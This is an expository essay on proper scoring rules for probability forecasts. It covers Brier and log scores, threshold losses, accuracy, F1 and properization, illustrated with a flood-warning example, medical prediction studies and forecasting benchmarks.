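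The training loss need not be the loss used for grading. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) fine-tuned two models that predict numerical quantities from tables of data, using several different proper scores. The choice of training score changed the results on the other scores, and training on a score didn't always give the best result on that score. They suggest choosing the training score by experiment, like any other setting, and choosing the evaluation score to suit the decisions at stake.

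### Ten events and two verdicts

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, each state probabilities for the same ten yes-or-no events. A gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.65 every time. B gives it 0.99 for nine events and 0.0001 for the other.

| Forecaster | Mean one-sided Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.123 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.100 | 0.93 |

B wins on the Brier score, but A wins clearly on the log score. Almost all of B's total log loss, 9.21 of 9.30, comes from the one surprise. If B had given that outcome a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.0001, B would have won on the log score too, but its mean Brier score would have fallen only from 0.100 to 0.096.

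The case for A is that its forecasts made these ten outcomes about 147 times as probable as B's did. B also gave one of them a probability of only 1 in 10,000. Either something very unusual happened or B's extreme probabilities are unreliable, and the second seems far more likely. An insurer who relied on B would have sold cover against that outcome for about one ten-thousandth of the payout.

The case for B is that most decisions have limited stakes, and B was almost exactly right nine times out of ten. Suppose the events are floods on ten different days, five of which turn out dry, and the river authority warns whenever the probability is above 0.2. A said 0.35 on the dry days, so the authority would have issued five false alarms, for a loss of 5 units. With B's forecasts it would have made only one mistake, for a loss of 4 units if it was a missed flood or 1 if it was a false alarm. But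 for a decision with a threshold of 0.5, A would have made no mistakes. The log score puts far more weight than the Brier score on thresholds near 0 and 1.

I would trust B for routine decisions with moderate thresholds, but not for anything that depends on whether a risk is 1% or 0.01%. Ten events are too few to say much more about either forecaster.

### Conventions and common misreadings

A Brier score is hard to interpret unless you know which version it is. Besides the one-sided score and Brier's original sum over classes, there is a version that divides the sum by the number of classes. *Who has the best probabilities?* halves the sum and flips its sign, so that higher is better. For the football forecast of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the sum is 0.375, the average over classes is 0.125 and the halved version is −0.1875.

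Averaging the squared errors over classes can make a poor forecast look good. A forecaster who knows nothing about ten possible outcomes and gives each a probability of 0.1 has squared errors that sum to 0.9 but average only 0.09. A forecaster who knows nothing about a two-outcome question and gives each outcome 0.5 scores 0.25 when the score counts the squared error for only one outcome.

Confusing the summed and averaged versions of the Brier score can also cause errors in code. *Minimal Superior Penalties* examines a method that adds a fixed penalty to the Brier score whenever the most probable class is wrong, so that every correct classification scores better than every incorrect one. An earlier paper derived the penalty for the summed score, but its released code applied it to the averaged score. The penalty was therefore tens to hundreds of times larger than necessary, depending on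 the number of classes.

Hoessly's article describes misreadings of the one-sided score in medical research. One is the belief that a perfect model would score 0. A model that states every risk correctly still scores above 0 if any patient's true risk is strictly between 0 and 1, so a score of 0 on real data is a reason to suspect an error.

Another mistake is to compare scores from different groups of patients, even groups in which the event is equally common. Perfect forecasts have an expected score of 0.25 if every patient has a true risk of 0.5, about 0.17 if the risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 0 if half the patients have a risk of 0 and half a risk of 1. An earlier version of the article, Hoessly (2025), simulated patients using models fitted to American health survey data. Predictions of osteoporosis that were too high by 0.1 had a median score of 0.064, while perfect predictions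 of smoking had a median score of 0.168.

A low Brier score doesn't show that a model is calibrated. Suppose one model correctly predicts risks of 0.3 and 0.7 for two patients. A second model predicts 0.445 and 1 for two other patients, whose true risks are 0.2 and 0.8. The expected Brier score is 0.21 for both models, although the second overestimates risk by more than 0.2 on average.

Researchers often compare a model with a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of the event. Hoessly warns that a perfect model can score about the same as this constant forecast if the patients' true risks are all similar, and can even score worse by chance. In the 2025 simulations of 300 patients with true risks spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, perfect predictions scored worse than the constant forecast about 6% of the time.

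### Which forecasting platforms use which score

According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. Metaculus says it chose the log score because it is interested in rare but consequential events, and the log score is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%. Metaculus avoids infinite losses by restricting forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

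Metaculus doesn't show users the raw log score, partly because users found it unintuitive that the score was always negative. Its Baseline score rescales the log score to give 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect forecast. On this scale, a forecast of 99.9% scores 99.9 if it is right and −897 if it is wrong. The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. This partly compensates for the question's difficulty.

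Comparing forecasters can create new incentives, even if the underlying score is proper. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives the example of someone who uses puppet accounts to make bad forecasts so that their own look better.

AI forecasting benchmarks are divided in the same way. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) compares AI systems with professional forecasters by head-to-head Peer scores, which derive from the log score. ForecastBench, another benchmark, uses the Brier score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give strict properness as the most important reason for this, but complain that the numbers are hard to explain to anyone. ForecastBench therefore now reports a "Brier Index":

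Brier Index = (1 − √(mean Brier score)) × 100%

A forecaster who always predicts 50% scores 50%, and a perfect forecaster scores 100%. The benchmark's expert human forecasters achieved a Brier score of 0.086, which converts to about 70.6%.

The announcement originally said that the index was strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. Readers spotted the mistake, and Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew the claim in March 2026. On a single question, the index is 100% minus the absolute error, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 maximizes their expected score by reporting 1. The problem shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. With ten independent questions, each with a probability of 0.7, the best report is very close to 0.7. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions and takes the square root only after averaging, so the correction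 didn't change its rankings.

ForecastBench also compares forecasters who answered different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the human experts answered a fixed set in mid-2024, while newer AI systems answer entirely different questions. The benchmark adjusts its Brier scores for question difficulty to compensate, so its comparison between people and AI systems depends on that adjustment as well as on the forecasts.

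## Losses that grade only the decision

A forecast of 0.4 instead of 0.3 costs the river authority nothing unless it changes what the authority does. A *threshold loss* uses a cut-off to turn the forecast into a decision and counts only the cost of a wrong decision. It is proper only if the cut-off matches the relative costs of acting needlessly and failing to act.

### The cost threshold

Let a be the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a miss. If the probability of a flood is p, a warning has an expected loss of (1 − p)a, and no warning has an expected loss of pm. The warning is cheaper when (1 − p)a < pm, which rearranges to

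p > c, where c = a / (a + m)

With a = 1 and m = 4, the threshold c is 0.2. At p = 0.3, the authority should warn, because the expected loss is 0.7 with a warning and 1.2 without one. At p = 0.1, it should not warn, because the expected loss is 0.9 with a warning and 0.4 without one. At p = 0.2, the expected loss is 0.8 either way.

Here a and m are the extra costs of choosing wrongly, compared with the right choice in the same weather. Suppose that closing the shops costs 1 unit whether or not a flood comes, and that an unannounced flood costs 4. A false alarm costs 1 unit more than correctly staying open, and a miss costs 3 units more than a correct warning, so a is 1, m is 3 and c is 1/4. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses this version, in which c is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

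Only the relative harm of the two errors matters, which helps when nobody can put a number on either harm alone. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Guidelines often recommend advanced surgery when the probability is at least 10%. A surgeon who follows them accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting between 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues want the threshold to be based on medical consequences like these, and object to choosing the cut-off that maximises some statistic in the data.

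### When the cut-off fits the costs and when it doesn't

Suppose the authority warns whenever the forecast is above 0.2, and the forecaster's loss is 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss. An honest report then always leads to the action with the lower expected loss, so no other report can do better, and the loss is proper. It isn't strictly proper, because any report on the same side of 0.2 leads to the same action.

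Now suppose the authority keeps the same costs but warns only when the forecast is above 0.5. Here are the expected losses under both cut-offs for a forecaster who believes p = 0.3:

| Report | Cut-off 0.2 | Cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.21 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With the cut-off at 0.5, a forecaster who believes 0.3 has an expected loss of 1.2 from reporting 0.3 but only 0.7 from reporting 0.6, so the loss is improper. For any belief p between 0.2 and 0.5, a report above 0.5 lowers the expected loss by 5p − 1, which is 0.5 at p = 0.3 and approaches 1.5 as p nears 0.5. Outside that range, for example at 0.1 or 0.8, the forecaster can't do better than an honest report, because cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5 lead to the same action.

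In this case the lie helps the town, since the authority should warn at 0.3. The opposite mismatch is more harmful. Suppose the authority correctly warns above 0.2, but grades the forecaster by the number of wrong decisions, counting unneeded warnings and missed warnings equally. A forecaster who believes 0.3 and says so causes a warning, which is wrong with probability 0.7. If they say 0.1, there is no warning, which is wrong with probability only 0.3. The forecaster therefore expects a better grade for saying 0.1, which prevents a warning that the authority ought to give.

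Medical researchers make this second mistake when they pick a threshold of 10% and then report the percentage of patients classified correctly. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The model's probabilities were too low on average, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. A simple correction brought the probabilities closer to the observed frequencies, and every strictly proper measure improved. But nearly all the single-number summaries of classification at the 10% threshold became markedly worse. Raising the probabilities moved more women above 10%, so the model missed fewer malignant tumours but recommended more unnecessary operations. That can be an improvement if missing a malignant tumour is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, but a measure that counts both errors equally doesn't reflect this.

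Before the correction, the ADNEX model with a 10% cut-off missed 20 malignant tumours and would have led to advanced surgery for 164 women with benign tumours. If a miss counts 9 and an unnecessary advanced surgery counts 1, the total loss is 344. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would have had a loss of 460, because 460 had benign tumours. Medical papers usually express such comparisons as *net benefit*, the proportion of true positives minus the proportion of false positives multiplied by c/(1 − c). Net benefit was 0.44 for ADNEX at 10%, and about 0.43 for advanced surgery for everyone. Flores and colleagues show that, on a given set of patients, net benefit at c ranks models exactly as the threshold loss with the matching cut-off does. Net benefit is therefore also proper but not strictly proper, which Van Calster and colleagues call "semi-proper".

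### Equal costs, several outcomes and abstaining

If a false alarm and a miss have the same loss, c is 0.5. When that loss is 1, the average threshold loss is the *misclassification error*, the fraction of cases whose forecast falls on the wrong side of 0.5. Accuracy is one minus this fraction.

Accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which is a strong assumption. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing it would give wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release the same weight, which most legal systems don't. Accuracy also produces odd results for rare events. If floods follow one evening in a hundred and the forecast never exceeds 0.5, an authority that maximizes accuracy never warns and is right 99% of the time. Under its real costs, the authority should warn whenever the forecast probability of a flood is above 0.2.

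The same reasoning works for any number of outcomes and actions. Ferrer and Ramos set it out with a table of costs, one for each combination of outcome and action, and the actions needn't correspond one-to-one with the outcomes. The best action is the one whose costs, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, add up to the least. Suppose the authority distinguishes minor from severe floods and can also evacuate the town:

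| Action | No flood | Minor flood | Severe flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Warning | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Evacuation | 5 | 4 | 0 |

If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, the expected losses of the three actions are 2.0, 1.2 and 4.5, so a warning is best. If they are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the expected losses are 6.8, 3.5 and 3.3, so the authority should evacuate, even though no flood is still the most likely outcome. Accuracy depends only on which outcome has the highest probability, so it gives these two forecasts the same score.

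An option to abstain is one more action. Suppose that, in the original two-outcome problem, the authority can keep crews on standby at a loss of 0.5 units and avoid any other loss. Standby is better than doing nothing when 4p > 0.5, and better than a warning when 1 − p > 0.5. The authority should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.125, use standby between 0.125 and 0.5, and warn above 0.5. If the loss from standby were more than 0.8 units, standby would never be the best action, because one of the other two always has an expected loss of 0.8 or less.

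A loss that applies these cut-offs is proper but again not strictly proper, since forecasts of 0.13 and 0.49 both lead to standby. But it divides forecasts into three ranges, instead of the two that a yes-or-no decision gives. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) covers a version for numerical predictions. A model either states a number and receives the squared error as its loss, or abstains and receives a fixed loss. The best policy is to abstain whenever the predicted variance exceeds the fixed loss.

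### The dispute over accuracy

Statisticians disagree about whether accuracy, the proportion classified correctly, is proper. In *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), the biostatistician Frank Harrell calls it an improper score and warns that choosing it "will result in a bogus model". Brehmer and Gneiting rejected claims of impropriety "in the blogosphere", linking to two of Harrell's posts as examples. They maintain that misclassification error is proper but not strictly proper, and agree with Harrell that it has serious limitations.

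The statistician Stephan Kolassa argued in a 2018 discussion on the question-and-answer site Cross Validated, *Is accuracy an improper scoring rule in a binary classification setting*, that accuracy does not grade a probability. It compares the outcome with a yes-or-no classification, not with a probability as a scoring rule does. On this view, asking whether accuracy is proper is a category error, because accuracy isn't a scoring rule until someone adds a cut-off that turns probabilities into classifications.

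They also have to assume that the cut-off is 0.5. Kolassa accepted that accuracy with this cut-off is proper, despite opening the same answer with the words "Accuracy is an improper scoring rule." A second answer in the thread shows that with a cut-off of 0.6, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.55 does better to report something above 0.6. That answer fixes this by reducing the loss for a miss to 2/3 while leaving the loss for a false alarm at 1. This agrees with the threshold formula, since 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6.

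The last assumption is that "proper" allows ties. Harrell seems to have changed his position on this. The text of another post, *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*, now describes accuracy as not *strictly* proper, though "improper" remains in the title.

In a footnote to their 2026 paper, Schneider and colleagues deny that accuracy on a single case is a proper scoring rule, but add that it can still be written as a threshold loss at 0.5, "rather by coincidence than by principle". They are right if accuracy is computed from a yes-or-no classification. But they define the value of a forecast as the value of the best action under it, so their measure already includes the thresholding. Accuracy is then a threshold loss whose cut-off matches the losses it assigns to the two kinds of error, which makes it proper. The 0.5 is not a coincidence,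 because it is the optimal cut-off when both kinds of error are equally bad.

Harrell's main evidence is a simulation of 400 people in which the true probability of an outcome depended on age and sex. A standard statistical test showed that both mattered. Yet the model that used only age had the highest accuracy, and a model with no predictors was only slightly less accurate than one that used only sex. Kolassa cites this as a case where accuracy is improper because the people differ from one another.

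The true probabilities still have the highest expected accuracy in this population, because if 0.5 is the best cut-off for each person, it is also the best for any mixture of people. The simulation shows only that accuracy is a poor way to tell the two models apart. From Harrell's formula, the true probability passes 0.5 at about age 31 for men and at 50 for women. If half the people are men, a good model that uses only age would pass 0.5 at about 41. The two models make different decisions only for men between 31 and 41 and women between 41 and 50. Their true probabilities are all between about 0.41 and 0.59, so the right decision for them is only slightly more likely to turn out correct than the wrong one. In a sample of 400, the worse model can easily score higher by chance.

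The disagreement is mostly about whether the cut-off is part of the loss and whether "proper" means "strictly proper". Everyone involved accepts the arithmetic, and nobody recommends accuracy for grading probabilities. The distinction still matters in practice because the two faults need different remedies. A mismatched cut-off gives forecasters a reason to misreport, which can be removed by moving the cut-off or changing the costs. When the cut-off is matched, they have no reason to misreport, but no choice of cut-off gives them a reason to be precise.

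### Why decisions are poor training targets

Suppose floods followed 30 of 100 evenings, and a model has to give the same probability every evening. Under the threshold loss with a cut-off of 0.2, the average loss is 1.2 for every probability below 0.2 and 0.7 for every probability above it. If the model starts at 0.1, a small step in either direction doesn't change the loss, so the slope is zero and training leaves the model at 0.1. Under cross-entropy, the slope at 0.1 is not zero, and training moves the model towards 0.3.

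A richer model has the same difficulty, because a small change in its parameters affects the threshold loss only if it moves some evening's forecast across the cut-off, and then the loss jumps. Buja and colleagues call misclassification error an intrinsically unstable criterion for fitting models and say that threshold losses "call for surrogate loss functions", meaning strictly proper ones that a computer can minimise. In the derivative test for proper losses, the threshold loss has a weight w that is zero except for a spike at the cut-off.

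Even a perfect search would not determine the probability, because 0.21, 0.3 and 0.99 all minimise the threshold loss in the example with 100 evenings. This is harmless as long as the costs stay the same, but suppose the town builds a wall that reduces the cost of a missed flood from 4 units to 1.5. The cost threshold rises to 0.4. An authority with a forecast of 0.3 then stops warning and has an expected loss of 0.45, while one with a forecast of 0.99 keeps warning and has an expected loss of 0.7. This illustrates Harrell's practical objection to classification in general, which is that the analyst who fixes the cut-off makes a decision that belongs to the person who bears the costs, and has to redo the work whenever those costs change.

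Minimising the threshold loss can lead to better decisions than minimising a strictly proper loss when the model is too crude to produce the right probabilities. The model in the earlier example must give high-river evenings exactly twice the probability of low-river ones, but the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.02. Fitting it with the Brier score led the authority to warn every evening, with an expected loss of 0.74. Minimising the threshold loss would instead give low-river evenings some probability between 0.1 and 0.2, so the authority would warn only when the river is high, and its expected loss would be 0.29. Buja and colleagues note more generally that a biased model may give a good boundary for one decision even when its probabilities are wrong, though each new threshold then needs its own fit. A common compromise is a strictly proper loss that puts most of its weight near the relevant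 threshold.

### F1 and other measures that are not sums

Machine-learning papers often report F1, particularly when the event is rare. It is the harmonic mean of *precision*, the fraction of warnings that a flood followed, and *recall*, the fraction of floods that came after a warning. An equivalent formula is

F1 = 2 × (correct warnings) / (warnings + floods)

A higher F1 is better, and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, F1 is not an average of grades for separate cases. Suppose there are ten floods and the authority issues ten warnings, all correct. One additional false alarm lowers F1 from 1 to 0.952. If only one of the ten warnings was correct, the same false alarm lowers F1 from 0.1 to 0.095, a drop about a tenth as large. No table of costs can reproduce this, because how much a mistake lowers F1 depends on what happened on all the other evenings. Schneider and colleagues describe this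 by saying that F1 is not "pointwise-separable".

The definition of a proper loss compares reports for one forecast at a time, so it doesn't apply directly to F1. To get the highest F1 over a long record, an authority should warn on evenings when the probability of a flood is more than half of the F1 it ends up with. This is because one more warning, on an evening with flood probability p, adds 2p to the expected numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2p is greater than its current value. An authority that can achieve an F1 of 0.9 should therefore warn above 0.45, and one that can achieve only 0.3 should warn above 0.15, even if false alarms and missed floods are equally harmful to both.

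Van Calster and colleagues state that F1 becomes semi-proper if the cut-off equals the overall frequency of the event. This can't be true in general. Suppose that, out of every 100 evenings, 30 have a flood probability of 0.9, 20 have a probability of 0.4 and 50 have no chance of a flood. The overall frequency is then 0.35. With that cut-off, honest forecasts lead to 50 warnings and, over a long record, an F1 of 70/85, or 0.824. If a forecaster falsely says 0.2 on the 20 evenings when the probability is 0.4, there are only 30 warnings, and F1 rises to 54/65, or 0.831. With the authority's real costs, leaving out those 20 warnings is a serious mistake, because issuing them has an expected loss of 12 units, compared with 32 for doing nothing.

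F1 also ignores the dry evenings on which the authority rightly did nothing, and it depends on which outcome one treats as the event. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX had an F1 of 0.82 for detecting malignant tumours, but the same decisions give an F1 of 0.76 for detecting benign ones. F1 was the only one of the 32 measures reviewed by Van Calster and colleagues that was both improper and unclear about whether it measured statistical performance or the value of decisions. They limit this criticism to tasks in which correct negatives are well defined. That excludes, for instance, software that marks suspicious spots on a scan, because nobody can count the places it correctly left unmarked.

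### How researchers evaluate classifiers in practice

Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to record which measures appeared in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at ICML and FAccT, where more than half the papers used it. At CHIL the most common was AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, and fewer than 5% used log loss.

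AUC-ROC requires no cut-off, but it depends only on the order of the forecasts. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC-ROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery. Flores and colleagues think AUC-ROC suits situations with a fixed quota, such as a hospital with a limited number of intensive-care beds, where the decision about one patient affects the others. They argue that most deployed classifiers face separate decisions with uncertain costs, for which they recommend the Brier score or log loss. They also observe that researchers rarely train on accuracy. Researchers often fit models with a strictly proper loss, then choose between the finished models using a measure with a fixed cut-off.

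The survey counts measures and doesn't show how many of these papers reached a wrong conclusion. Some of them probably used accuracy reasonably. Harrell recommends classification for problems like reading printed letters, where the inputs nearly always determine the one right answer. If a model is almost certain about every case and almost always right, the choice of cut-off matters little. It matters far more in medicine or sentencing, where two people with identical records can have different outcomes.

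Software defaults may explain part of the habit. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, the default scoring method for a classifier returns accuracy at a fixed 50% cut-off. In *SLEP025*, a formal proposal to the project, Lorentzen (2025) blamed this default for "blind usage, without critical thinking". The proposal, since rejected, was to phase out the default over about two years in favour of a rescaled Brier score, which compares a model's mean squared error with that of a constant forecast.

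## Making a loss proper by acting on the forecast first

If the cut-off is 0.5 and a missed flood costs four times as much as a false alarm, a forecaster who believes the chance of a flood is 0.3 does best to report a higher number, such as 0.6. The river authority can remove this incentive by having a clerk adjust the forecasts. The clerk treats each forecast as the forecaster's real belief and passes on the report with the lowest expected loss under that belief. A forecast of 0.3 becomes 0.6 and a forecast of 0.1 stays at 0.1, so the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating.

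The same trick works for almost any loss. Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid described it in 2004 in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. Dawid's *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (2007) built a general theory on it, in which any decision problem also yields an entropy function and a divergence. Brehmer and Gneiting named it *properization* and noted that several authors had already used it without saying so.

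### The construction and its proof

Let L(a, y) be the loss from action a when the outcome is y, and let L(a, p) be its expected value when the outcome has probability p. The action can be a warning, a number or a whole probability distribution. For each forecast q, the *Bayes act* a_q is the action with the lowest expected loss if q is the right probability. The new loss is

S(q, y) = L(a_q, y)

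The evaluator does whatever would be best if the forecast were correct, and charges the forecaster for the result. For a forecaster who believes p,

expected loss of reporting q = L(a_q, p) ≥ L(a_p, p) = expected loss of reporting p

The two equalities restate the definition of S. The inequality holds because no action has a lower expected loss under p than a_p. S is therefore proper even if L is not. Dawid and Musio give essentially this one-line proof and conclude that almost any decision problem has an associated proper scoring rule.

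The proof requires a Bayes act for every forecast that the evaluator accepts. If several actions tie, the evaluator can choose any of them, but must do so in advance. Suppose a false alarm and a miss each give a loss of 1, so that warning and not warning are equally good at a forecast of 0.5. If the evaluator waited for the weather and then picked whichever action had turned out well, a report of 0.5 would always receive zero loss, and everyone would give it. Any rule fixed beforehand keeps the loss proper, though the choice of rule can affect the losses forecasters receive. When the true probability is 0.3, a forecaster who reports 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.7 if the rule is to warn and 0.3 if the rule is not to warn.

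The evaluator must also use the same loss to choose the action and to score it. The authority that warned when the forecast was above 0.2 but counted both kinds of error equally broke this rule, so a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.3 could lower their expected loss by reporting 0.1.

The proof also requires that the action not influence the outcome, because the same p appears on both sides of the inequality. Grünwald and Dawid state this as an assumption about Nature, which "takes no account" of the action chosen. The assumption is reasonable if a flood warning only tells people to move their cars. If the warning also led engineers to open a relief channel, the probability of a flood would depend on the forecast, and the proof would no longer apply.

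The construction also covers F1, which doesn't split into a separate grade for each evening, if the evaluator treats a whole record as one outcome and a whole list of warnings as one action. Suppose there are two evenings with independent flood probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and F1 counts as 1 if there are no floods and no warnings. The expected F1 is 0.24 with no warnings, 0.52 with a warning on the first evening only, and about 0.59 with warnings on both, so the Bayes act is to warn on both evenings. If the evaluator always issues the list of warnings with the highest expected F1 under the stated probabilities, one minus the resulting F1 is a proper loss for the forecast of the two evenings together.

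### Back to the flood warning

A false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed flood has a loss of 4, so the Bayes act is to warn whenever the forecast is above 0.2. The construction therefore moves the cut-off for the flood decision from 0.5 to 0.2. The clerk who turns 0.3 into 0.6 and leaves the cut-off at 0.5 also issues the warning. Either way, a forecaster who believes 0.3 and reports it now has an expected loss of 0.7 instead of 1.2, and can't lower it by reporting a different probability.

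A forecaster could already get 0.7 under the old rule by saying 0.6. Grünwald and Dawid show that the construction doesn't change the lowest expected loss a forecaster can attain, whatever the forecaster believes. Under the old rule, two forecasters with the same beliefs got different grades if only one of them had worked out how to exploit the cut-off. The new rule gives them the same grade, so it compares their forecasting more fairly.

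The new loss is proper for the original forecast but not for the processed number. The clerk's 0.6 is an instruction to warn. An insurer who read it as the probability of a flood would think the risk twice as high as the forecaster does, so the authority should publish and store the original 0.3.

### What becomes of familiar losses

Under absolute error, the best report is 0 for any belief below 1/2 and 1 for any belief above it. If the evaluator replaces the forecast with this best report, the forecaster's loss is 0 when the more likely outcome happens and 1 when it doesn't. Brehmer and Gneiting's first example is that properizing absolute error gives misclassification error. Properizing |y − q|^r for any positive r below 1 gives the same result, because the best report is again 0 or 1.

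With this change, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 no longer has a reason to report 0. The drawback is that misclassification error, unlike absolute error, gives forecasts of 0.1 and 0.3 the same score.

Properization has a similar effect on a criterion that statisticians have used to choose between models that predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's river level. The forecaster states a mean and a variance, and the loss is the squared error of the mean plus the stated variance. A larger stated variance always raises the loss, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by stating the mean they believe and a variance of zero. Brehmer and Gneiting show that properization turns this criterion into the squared error of the mean. The loss then no longer depends on the stated variance, so forecasters can state their real variance without a penalty but gain nothing by doing so.

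The construction doesn't change a loss that is already proper. Under such a loss, reporting q is a best response to the belief q, so the evaluator can choose q and leave the forecast alone. For the Brier and log scores, the evaluator has to choose q because it is the only best response. Since the construction produces a proper loss, applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

It also follows that every proper loss comes from some decision problem, even if only the artificial one in which the actions are the reports themselves. *Persuasive Privacy* (Bon, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) uses this correspondence in both directions to measure how much privacy people lose when an organisation publishes statistics about them. In its setup, an outsider sees the published figures and acts on them, for instance by naming an interval of fixed length meant to contain somebody's private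 value. The person keeps their privacy if the value lies outside the interval. If the outsider always takes the Bayes act, the remaining privacy is a proper score for the outsider's beliefs. An analyst can therefore start from a harmful action or from a ready-made proper score.

### When the repaired loss is strictly proper

Cubed error, |y − q|³, is improper, but its repaired version is strictly proper. For a belief p, the expected loss of a report a is (1 − p)a³ + p(1 − a)³. Setting the slope to zero gives (1 − p)a² = p(1 − a)², so the best report is

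a_p = √p / (√p + √(1 − p))

For p = 0.3 this is about 0.396. The table shows the expected loss of several reports when the belief is 0.3, first when the report itself is graded and then when the evaluator's response to it is graded instead.

| Report | Expected cubed error of the report | Evaluator's response | Expected cubed error of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.219 | 0.250 | 0.138 |
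| 0.3 | 0.122 | 0.396 | 0.110 |
| 0.396 | 0.110 | 0.447 | 0.113 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 0.750 | 0.300 |

Once the evaluator does the processing, the honest report of 0.3 has the lowest expected loss. A forecaster who still reports 0.396 does slightly worse, because the evaluator shifts the number a second time.

We can also recover the exact forecast from the evaluator's response. Solving the formula for p gives p = a² / (a² + (1 − a)²), so a response of 0.396 corresponds to a forecast of 0.3. With a threshold, a warning shows only that the forecast was above 0.2.

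The loss is strictly proper if each forecast has only one Bayes act and different forecasts have different Bayes acts. If q differs from p, then a_q differs from a_p, so a_q has a higher expected loss under p because a_p is the only best action there. The second condition is necessary because two forecasts that lead to the same action have the same loss whatever happens. A decision with a finite number of actions therefore cannot produce a strictly proper loss, since there are infinitely many possible forecasts.

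A one-to-one map is not enough. Under a constant loss, every report is a best response to every belief, so the evaluator can nominate q as the response to q, but every forecast gets the same loss. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (Mey and Loog, 2019) gives the exact condition for two outcomes. The action nominated for one forecast must not be among the best actions for any other. Ties are harmless if this condition holds, as when two actions differ only in name.

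The repaired loss can differ from the original in what it emphasises. For repaired cubed error, the weight w in the derivative test is 0.75 at a forecast of 0.5 and about 10.5 at 0.01. The Brier score has the same weight at both forecasts, while the log score's weight rises from 4 to about 101. Repaired cubed error therefore emphasises accuracy about small risks more than the Brier score does, but less than the log score does.

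The action doesn't have to be a probability. *Boosting*, a method that combines many simple classifiers into a stronger one, assigns each case a number F, which can be any real number. Its usual loss is e^(−F) if the event happens and e^F if it doesn't. The best response to a probability q is half the logarithm of q/(1 − q), which is different for every q. Buja and colleagues substituted this response into the loss and obtained a strictly proper loss, which is √((1 − q)/q) if the event happens and √(q/(1 − q)) if it doesn't.

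People who fit models can use the same relationship in reverse. If floods followed 30 of 100 evenings, a model that gives the same number every evening minimises cubed error by giving 0.396. Converting that number back gives 0.3. Mey and Loog study when estimates of this kind approach the true probabilities as the data grow. However, a model may produce numbers that are not the best response to any probability. If the outcomes are coded −1 and 1 and the loss is squared error, the best response to q is 2q − 1, which always lies between −1 and 1, but an unrestricted model can produce 1.2.

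A one-to-one correction can also deal with faulty observations. Suppose the authority learns about floods from a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not there is a flood. A forecaster who believes 0.3 expects the sensor to record a flood with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If the authority applies the Brier score to the sensor's record, the forecaster does best to report 0.34. The authority can convert each forecast q to 0.1 + 0.8q before scoring it, so that the forecaster does best only by reporting 0.3. Brehmer and Gneiting derive a version for measured quantities, in which the evaluator adds the measurement noise to the forecast distribution before comparing it with the observation. Both corrections require the evaluator to know the distribution of the instrument's errors.

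### When there is no best response

Some losses have no Bayes act, so the evaluator has nothing to substitute. The *linear score* is minus the probability the forecaster gave to what happened or, for a continuous quantity, minus the probability density. The construction works with two outcomes, where the linear score is absolute error minus 1, but fails for continuous quantities such as tomorrow's river level, where the score has no Bayes act.

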